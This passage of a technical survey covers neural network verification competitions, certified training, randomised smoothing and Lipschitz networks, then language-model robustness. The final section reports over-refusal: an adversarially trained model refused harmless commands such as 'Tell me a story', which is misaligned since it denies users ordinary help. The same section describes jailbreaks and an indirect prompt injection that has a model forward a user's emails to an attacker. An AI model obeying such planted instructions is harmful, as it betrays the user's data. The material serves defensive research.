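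Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, obtained a more representative figure by running α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be verifiable on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. With 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it failed to reach an answer in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. The failure rate for one wide network was 14%.

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that set, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. This is a large advance on 2018, when Wong and Kolter considered their method infeasible for ImageNet, but a smaller one than one might infer from the parameter count. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and changing only a few pixels leaves most ReLUs stable,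 which makes the proof much easier.

Properties can be narrow in other ways too. In one set, a robot's camera can move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by only 0.00025 degrees. Most properties that cover a network's whole input range are for networks with two to six input variables.

The competition's CIFAR-100 networks are about 70 times smaller than WRN-70-16, which long led RobustBench, so the competition provides no evidence that verifiers can handle the most robust image classifiers.

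A specification format introduced in 2026 expands the range of properties by letting one property refer to several networks or several runs of the same network. Four verifiers used it to refute all 50 properties in a set that tests whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases.

### Wrong answers

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. The 2026 totals include 955 wrong answers from the early-stage tool Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. Not all of these are false proofs, because the organisers also count a missing or invalid counterexample as wrong. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous in practice, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

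False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers don't know the right answer to most tasks and can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that set had discarded images for which a strong PGD attack succeeded, and no other verifier found a counterexample for any of the 200. ACT's result could therefore reflect a better method or an undetected bug. On another set, eight of the 72 properties were false, and the organisers marked ACT's answers wrong on seven of them.

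SobolBox's results show that a method can give many correct answers without being reliable. In 2026 it answered all 60 tasks in one set and all 32 in another correctly, although its "proofs" come from sampling. On a set of image generators, two of its 21 answers were wrong, and the penalties cancelled the points it had earned there.

Two benchmark sets address this problem directly. The networks in one of them, SAT ReLU, encode logical formulas, much like the networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete, and the set's designer knows which formulas have a solution. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 instances correctly.

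SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN also gave its only wrong answer of 2026 on this benchmark. The results show that PGD can miss many adversarial examples, but because the networks are artificial, they do not establish how often this happens in ordinary classifiers.

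### Rounding errors

Some disagreements between verifiers have no clear right answer. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add a layer's terms in different orders, which can change whether an output very close to the limit violates the property.

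Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the 2025 competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. More counterexamples then counted as valid, so more of the tools' claimed proofs counted as wrong. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20, NNV's from 0 to 19 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17, while α,β-CROWN still had none.

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look false. Suppose the property is y < 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the true maximum of y is 0. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ an input that gives y = 0 passes as a counterexample. To allow for this, the 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. If its output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that found it still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise anyone else's proof. Ladner and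 colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference computer that runs the networks also rounds.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard exploited floating-point errors in Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. They looked for images that it certified as robust by a tiny margin, then found allowed perturbations that changed the network's answer. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

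A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every bound outwards, so that the computed region always contains the true one. PyRAT does this when it runs on a CPU. It had no wrong answers in 2026, and only two in 2025 even under the tolerant scoring.

### Proofs that another program can check

Researchers can also guard against bugs in a verifier by having it output a proof that a much simpler program can check. A branch-and-bound proof is a tree of cases. The checker must confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that none contains a counterexample.

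For a single case, the verifier can supply multipliers that combine the case's linear conditions into a contradiction. In the two-ReLU example, a counterexample needs r₁ − r₂ > 0.1. If x ≤ 0, then r₁ = 0 and r₂ ≥ 0. Substituting r₁ = 0 gives −r₂ > 0.1, and adding r₂ ≥ 0 gives 0 > 0.1. The checker needs only addition and multiplication, which it can do with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

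*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) developed proofs of this kind. The NeuralSAT team later published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025), and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combined proofs with simplified versions of the network. The competition does not yet require such proofs, although its organisers named them as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026.

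Checked proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, because confidence in a result would no longer depend on who or what wrote the verifier. But if a proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, the deployed network can still behave differently when its output is very close to the limit. Someone also has to decide whether the property is the right one to prove.

### Flight controllers and aircraft parts

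Verification is most informative when the property covers the conditions a system will meet, as in a proof that a neural network can stabilise a drone. The proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes V fall wherever V is positive but below some level c, a drone that starts in that region stays there and settles at the target.

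The competition includes a small version of this problem for a drone moving in a vertical plane. A single network with six inputs combines the controller, V and a model of the drone's motion. Each task is to determine whether the stability condition holds throughout a ring of states where V lies between two values. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 tasks, proving the condition on 68 rings and finding counterexamples on the other 12. PyRAT found eight counterexamples and NNV found nine, but neither could prove the condition on any ring.

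The 68 proofs cover every state in those rings, whereas test flights can only sample them. But the proofs apply to a neural network's approximation of the drone's motion, so a guarantee for a real drone would also require a bound on that approximation's error. The 12 counterexamples show that the condition fails in parts of the region tested.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, supplied three larger networks that estimate from sensor readings how much longer a component will last, so that airlines can replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs. Some of the properties to be verified limit how far the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of the readings shift by 5–40%. Others require the estimate to respond monotonically or to stay within an expected range for given readings.

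Seven verifiers settled all 62 of these tasks in 2026, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. For each refuted property, the verifier supplies sensor readings that violate it, which engineers can examine before deciding whether to retrain the network or restrict its use.

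## Training models that come with a guarantee, 2018–2026

Even the best current verifiers can prove very little about most image classifiers trained only against attacks. Certified training minimises a loss built from a provable bound, so that a verifier can prove the finished network's robustness. Wong and Kolter did this in 2017 with their convex bound, but it took at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary training. A year later, a method using the crudest bound available outperformed theirs.

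### Interval bound propagation

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on interval bounds, which verifiers had used mainly as a quick first estimate. Their method, IBP, needs about as much computation as two forward passes to calculate these bounds.

Let z be the network's ordinary logits, and let ẑ be the worst case that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. No permitted perturbation can cause a larger loss than ẑ does. Training minimises

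κ·L(z, y) + (1 − κ)·L(ẑ, y)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, while ε rises slowly from 0 to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that ε had to rise gradually.

They also tightened the bound by treating the last layer and the comparison of logits as one step. Suppose a hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, the correct logit is h + 0.5 and a wrong one is h. Bounding the logits separately gives the correct one a minimum of 0.5 and the wrong one a maximum of 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. Subtracting the logits first cancels h and gives the true margin, 0.5.

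On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with seven-step PGD and two minutes with a sped-up version of Wong and Kolter's method. IBP also lowered the best guaranteed error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%. The convex bound kept a small lead only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, IBP guaranteed an error of at most 93.87% at ε = 1/255. This was the first guarantee on that dataset that was better than guessing, but the network misclassified 84% of unperturbed images.

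Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, so these results surprised people. The bounds work because training changes the network until they are nearly exact. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, intervals alone guaranteed an error of at most 68.44%, barely worse than the 67.96% from an exact solver. In the earlier two-ReLU example, intervals were loose for the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), where the terms partly cancel, but the interval bound of 2.5 is exact for their sum, because both terms peak at x = 1. Training with IBP leads to weights that avoid such cancellation, which limits what the network can compute.

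### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

If a network has to contort itself to suit a loose bound, a tighter bound ought to give better results. Researchers repeatedly found the opposite. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five bounds and certified it at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, where a higher score means that the bound proves more images safe over a range of ε:

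| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for unstable ReLUs only (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is never looser than plain intervals, so it can certify any network that intervals can. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with intervals. This result must come from gradient descent failing to find the best network for hBox.

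Jovanović and colleagues blamed two properties of the tighter bounds. One is discontinuity. An example is a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the true minimum is 1, and intervals give exactly that. CROWN's area rule also gives 1 when w is just below 0, because it uses the flat line below the ReLU. When w rises just above 0, the rule switches to the sloping line and the bound drops to almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop.

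The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Both CROWN and the Wong–Kolter bound use the slope u/(u − l), where l and u depend on earlier weights, so the fractions become more deeply nested with each layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound as a function of a shift in the first layer's weights can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. The interval bound is a piecewise linear function of the same shift. Gradient descent can get stuck in the many local minima of the more complicated function.

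Of the five bounds, only intervals are both continuous and insensitive. This fits the results, but five bounds is a small sample, and the two properties do not explain how the other four rank. The hybrid of intervals and CROWN is discontinuous and sensitive, yet it trained a better network than Wong and Kolter's bound, which is sensitive but continuous.

A more controlled experiment varied tightness and continuity separately. The team widened every interval before each ReLU by ω, which loosens the bound but keeps it continuous. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1, so tightness helps when nothing else changes. At ω = 1, a variant that gained tightness by allowing a few jumps in the bound reached 81.8%, while one with very many jumps reached only 57.0%.

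Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by removing the supposed cause. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights. This average is always continuous and has shallower dips than the original loss. They estimated its gradient by comparing the losses at 128 pairs of opposite weight changes.

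With this smoothing, CROWN trained better networks than intervals in all four settings tried, which strongly supports the optimisation account. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, smoothed CROWN also beat ordinary interval training, by 38.95% to 37.69%. At ε = 8/255, however, it reached 22.19%, while ordinary interval training reached 25.72%. Something else favours intervals at large ε, possibly the strong restriction they place on the weights.

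A version of the smoothing that needs less computation worked on somewhat larger networks, again at small ε. On a network with 1.25 million parameters, CROWN reached 59.3% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, 3 percentage points more than the best interval-based method on the same network. CROWN is too slow to train the standard benchmark network, which has about 17 million parameters.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

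Most researchers kept using interval bounds but looked for ways to make them constrain the network less. An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an interval bound overestimates it, so a mixture of the two can give a closer estimate than either alone.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies interval bounds to only a small part of the perturbation set. It works in three steps:

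1. Run a PGD attack to find a damaging perturbed image.
2. Draw a box of half-width λε around that image, with λ below 1, and shift the box if necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation set.
3. Compute the interval loss over this small box and update the weights.

With λ = 0.1, the intervals entering the network are a tenth as wide, so much less error builds up on the way through.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2023, simply averages the two losses:

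(1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP

With an attack loss of 0.5, an interval loss of 30 and τ = 0.01, the mixed loss is about 0.8. A small τ is enough because the interval loss can be very large. Another method, TAPS, uses intervals for the early layers and an attack for the later ones, so their errors partly cancel.

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound, so the guarantee comes from a branch-and-bound verifier that checks the trained network on each image. The loss only has to produce a network on which the verifier succeeds.

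### What remains after fair tuning

The paper on each new method reported better results than the last, but the papers used different verifiers, schedules and amounts of tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) put the methods into one codebase with the same seven-layer network and verifier. They also fixed errors in how earlier code normalised activations, and tuned every method, including the old ones. In their CIFAR-10 results below, EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training. Ordinary training gets 91.3% on unperturbed images.

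| Training | Unperturbed, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unperturbed, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | near 0 | 78.7% | 35.9% | near 0 |
| EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | near 0 | 79.0% | 42.5% | near 0 |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

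The "near 0" entries are based on ten images per network, and the verifier could not resolve any of them within 1,000 seconds per image. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, though nobody expects it to be close to that.

At ε = 2/255, mixing an attack into training raised certified accuracy by 8 points and accuracy on unperturbed images by 11. At ε = 8/255, five years of work raised certified accuracy only 0.1 points above that of well-tuned IBP, although accuracy on unperturbed images rose by almost 6 points. Much of the progress reported in the literature came from comparing new methods with badly tuned old ones.

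Better verifiers would not help much either. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 is only 0.6 points below its accuracy under attack, so nearly all the images the verifier cannot certify are ones the network misclassifies under attack.

Mao and colleagues also measured how close interval bounds were to the tightest possible bounds on each network. At small ε the best networks had very loose intervals, so training had left their weights fairly free. Networks trained for large ε had much tighter intervals and fewer active units. This fits the pattern in the table, where loosening the restriction helps at 2/255 and achieves little at 8/255. Some images also seem to be hard for every method. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, six certified-training methods all failed to certify the same 93 of the 10,000 test images. If the methods failed independently, there would be no such images.

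The most recent improvement changes the attack half of the mixture and keeps the usual interval bound as the rest of the loss. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network against attacks. A student with the same architecture then learns to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The target margin is therefore finite, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger one. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student's logits for those classes should differ by log 8, about 2.1.

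The method, AD-CERT, reached 65.1% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 79.2% and 53.7%, respectively. The published figures for CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, were 64.6% and 35.5% certified accuracy, with slightly higher accuracy on unperturbed images. These figures suggest that AD-CERT leads by about half a point in certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their own setup, it reached only 59.8% at ε = 2/255, but they acknowledge that more tuning might close part of that gap.

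### Randomised smoothing

All these methods have to track a perturbation through every layer. Position papers and surveys usually contrast them with randomised smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs.

 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the exact radius that it can guarantee.

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for a label, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the label with the most votes. Suppose there are two classes and f gives the right label on a share p of all noisy copies of x. An attacker then moves x by a perturbation δ of ℓ2 length r. The certificate uses no fact about f except p, so it has to hold for the f that the move harms most:

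1. Along the direction of δ, the noisy copies form a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The attack moves its centre by r and changes nothing in any other direction.
2. The move takes most probability away from the points furthest back along δ. The worst f is therefore right on exactly those points, up to some threshold, and wrong beyond it.
3. For the share of right answers to be p, the threshold must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original centre. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
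4. After the attack the threshold is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the centre, so the share of right answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This share stays above one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. With more than two classes, if the runner-up's share is q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For a given p, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

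### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p, estimated from a sample of votes. If f is right on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, using the lower limit at 99.9% confidence instead of the observed 90% reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.55.

The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). At σ = 0.5, this caps the radius at 1.23 with 1,000 votes and at 1.91 with 100,000, an increase of about 55% for 100 times as many votes.

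Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) object in *LipNeXt* that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, which has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer. They also object that a certificate can be false, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. This second objection is weaker, because with 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the permitted chance of error from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

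### The dimension barrier

Smoothing works much less well against the ℓ∞ attacker used in most other benchmarks. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that length is 1.74, and certifying it at σ = 0.5 would require 99.975% of the votes to go to one class. For a full-size ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values at ε = 4/255, the length is 6.1, and certifying it at σ = 0.5 would take more than 10³⁴ unanimous votes. Raising σ to about 1.6 would reduce that to 100,000, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so the noise would obscure the picture.

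A better proof cannot remove the factor √d, because a certificate based only on the vote share must hold for every f with that share. The worst f in the derivation is a linear classifier, and its weight vector could point toward a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Changing the shape of the noise does not help much either if the noise is independent across pixels. Shifting every pixel by ε shifts their sum by εd, while the noise in the sum grows only as σ√d. If f depends on this sum, its vote will change unless σ is comparable to ε√d.

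### Denoising before the vote

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do this badly. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy in a single step, and the classifier labels the result. Neither model needs further training. The combination certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

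This resembles the denoising defences that attackers broke in 2018, but those relied on the denoiser to remove the attacker's perturbation. Here the denoiser and classifier together are f, and the radius follows from the vote even if an attacker could fool f on a single copy.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A third approach limits how fast the network's output can change. If a two-class network computes a score F(x) whose sign gives the answer, and K is its Lipschitz constant, a perturbation of length r changes the score by at most Kr. The answer is therefore safe within a radius of

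|F(x)| / K

With several classes, the margin between two logits replaces F. If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between any two logits has Lipschitz constant at most √2, so a margin of 1 guarantees a radius of about 0.71. One forward pass gives both the label and the certificate.

It is hard to find a K that is both correct and small. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but often one that is far too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together, however, the two layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that orthogonal matrices have a constant of exactly 1. Square orthogonal matrices also preserve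 every distance, so the product of their constants is the exact constant of the stack.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, and most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues removed much of the cost in LipNeXt by multiplying each weight matrix X by another orthogonal matrix at every step:

X ← X·exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A)

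The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is orthogonal. Because the steps are small, I + A + A²/2 usually approximates it well enough, and the program corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.

Convolutions were another obstacle. The team proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped round at its edges, preserves distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Instead of using the ReLU, which discards negative values, the network takes the absolute value of most channels.

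These changes allowed LipNeXt to grow to two billion parameters. On ImageNet it certified 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, with 57.0% accuracy on unperturbed images. A separate model trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%, up from a previous best of 14.2% for this type of network. At the smaller radius, the gain was only 0.5 percentage points over an earlier network with 86 million parameters, which had reached 40.7%, though that network used generated images and LipNeXt did not use them for this result.

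Width helped more than depth. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and classified 92.7% of unperturbed images correctly. However, that radius is small enough that, spread evenly over an image, it changes each pixel value by less than one brightness level out of 255.

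Lipschitz bounds can also work for the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, 4.5 points more than AD-CERT. At ε = 2/255 it certified 56.9%, 8 points less than AD-CERT.

### Comparing the guarantees

| | Interval-based training | Randomised smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, if the verifier is correct | Holds with chosen probability, often 99.9% | Certain, if the bound K is correct |
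| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2, or ℓ∞ for SortNet |
| Cost to certify an image | Up to 1,000 seconds of verification | Thousands of forward passes or more | One forward pass |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1% at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255 | | ℓ2: 81.7% at 36/255; ℓ∞: 40.4% at 8/255 |
| ImageNet | | 71% at 0.5 | 41.2% at 36/255, 22.4% at 1 |

Smoothing still has a large lead on ImageNet. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so a method that certifies 71% at a radius of 0.5 certifies at least 71% at 36/255 (about 0.14). Smoothing leads partly because it can use any pretrained model. Until recently, bound propagation could handle only a narrow range of architectures, as *Position* (2025) points out.

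Requiring a guarantee lowers accuracy most when ℓ∞ perturbations are large. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer classified 75.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 95.8% without an attack. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.4% and classified 54.8% of images correctly without an attack. Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are not strictly comparable, but the accuracies on unperturbed images are, and they differ by 41 points.

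Most of the difference in robustness between adversarial and certified training comes from scale. On the seven-layer benchmark network, EDAC reaches 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and AD-CERT certifies 35.8%, a gap of less than 7 points. Adversarial training then gained more than 30 points from larger networks and generated images. Interval-based training has more trouble using larger networks because the error in interval bounds grows exponentially with depth. On unperturbed images, however, EDAC is 25 points more accurate than AD-CERT even on the same small network.

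## Robustness of language models, 2023–2026

Since 2023, much of the research on adversarial robustness has moved from image classifiers to large language models, which read text and write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model write something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read during a task. For example, a user asks for a summary of new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to the attacker.

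### Where the 2018 framework fails

The min-max problem that Mądry and Kolter presented needs a set of allowed perturbations, a correct answer, and a loss that the attacker can increase by following gradients. In *Position*, a 2025 paper since retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that language models provide none of these.

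An altered photograph of a cat counts as an attack on an image classifier only if it still shows a cat, so it made sense to keep perturbations small. A language model should refuse to explain bomb-making whatever the prompt looks like, so the attacker may write any text of any length. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

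Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a token slightly in the way they can brighten a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and gradients poorly predict which of them will work. One widely used search makes 256,000 queries to find a single string of that length, according to figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

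A request can have many acceptable replies, so testers cannot just count misclassifications. They usually have another language model judge whether each reply is harmful. These judges often count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and attackers can fool them too. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because it removes the replies the judge would have flagged. Testers also have to measure usefulness, because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request.

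Much of this was already true of images. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that small norm balls did not describe real attackers either. The image problem was precise only because researchers had left out the part that was hard to define. Rando and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves, suggesting that the field may look worse because it has started working on real security problems. Some of these problems are also easier to score than jailbreaks. For example, a program can check whether the model forwarded the emails.

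The reply does not resolve the complaint about measurement. RobustBench used a fixed ε to track progress on images for years, but no benchmark for language models supports such a long comparison. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so an outsider may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They recommend studying narrow, formal problems alongside the real ones.

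### Adversarial training on embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so an attacker with access to the model's internals can perturb them with PGD, just as attacks on image classifiers perturb pixels.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a training method on this, called CAT. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a safe reply s, which is always a short refusal. Let E(x) be the embeddings of x. The attack takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ* that makes h most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. Training then minimises

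−log f(s | E(x) + δ*) + log f(h | E(x) + δ*) − log f(a | q)

where f is the probability the model gives to a reply, and q and a are an ordinary question and its answer. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. The second term has no lower limit, so training could go on reducing it for ever. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut the gradient of each of the first two terms to a thousandth once it passes a threshold.

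A variant called CAPO sets a finite target instead. It compares the model under attack with the original model f₀ on the unperturbed request:

r = log [ f(s | E(x) + δ*) / f₀(s | x) ] − log [ f(h | E(x) + δ*) / f₀(h | x) ]

and minimises (r − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target for r is 2, which means that the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should be about 7.4 times what they were in the original model. Because this keeps the model close to its original behaviour, CAPO needs no ordinary questions.

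The main advantage of CAT and CAPO is speed. They need 20 passes through the network to construct one attack, whereas the earlier method, R2D2, searches for actual text and needs 2,570. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 166 million passes and CAPO used 553,000, a 299-fold difference. This is partly because R2D2 processed 22 times as many examples. Per example, the difference was only about 13-fold, which is smaller than the difference per attack because R2D2 reuses attacks between updates.

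Perturbed embeddings almost never correspond to real tokens, and the ball of allowed perturbations does not include extra text that an attacker may add. Robustness inside the ball therefore does not formally imply robustness to text, but in practice it carried over well. One automated jailbreak method succeeded in 40% of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2, and in 10% on a similar model trained with CAT. Every attack tried on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, failed after CAPO training. However, each attack was tested on only 40 requests, so a true success rate of up to 7% would be consistent with that result.

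When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without the attack, robustness did not improve. Using one attack step instead of ten worked almost as well, although single-step training on images is prone to sudden collapse. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with only four models.

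### The loss of usefulness

The model trained with R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story", but answered when the same request came as a polite question. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had learnt to refuse commands, even harmless ones. This did not show up on standard benchmarks because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat, and the model refused mainly when that formatting was present. CAT and CAPO caused far fewer refusals of this kind.

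CAT still has a high cost on some models. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older reference model. They compared CAT with their own variant, ER-CAT. Attack success below is for a search that appends a string of tokens to the request:

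| Model | Preferred: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
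| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

ER-CAT comes from a theorem about a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linearity. The model reads N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one, while an attacker perturbs M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size ε, its error under attack is at most a constant plus something proportional to

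(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

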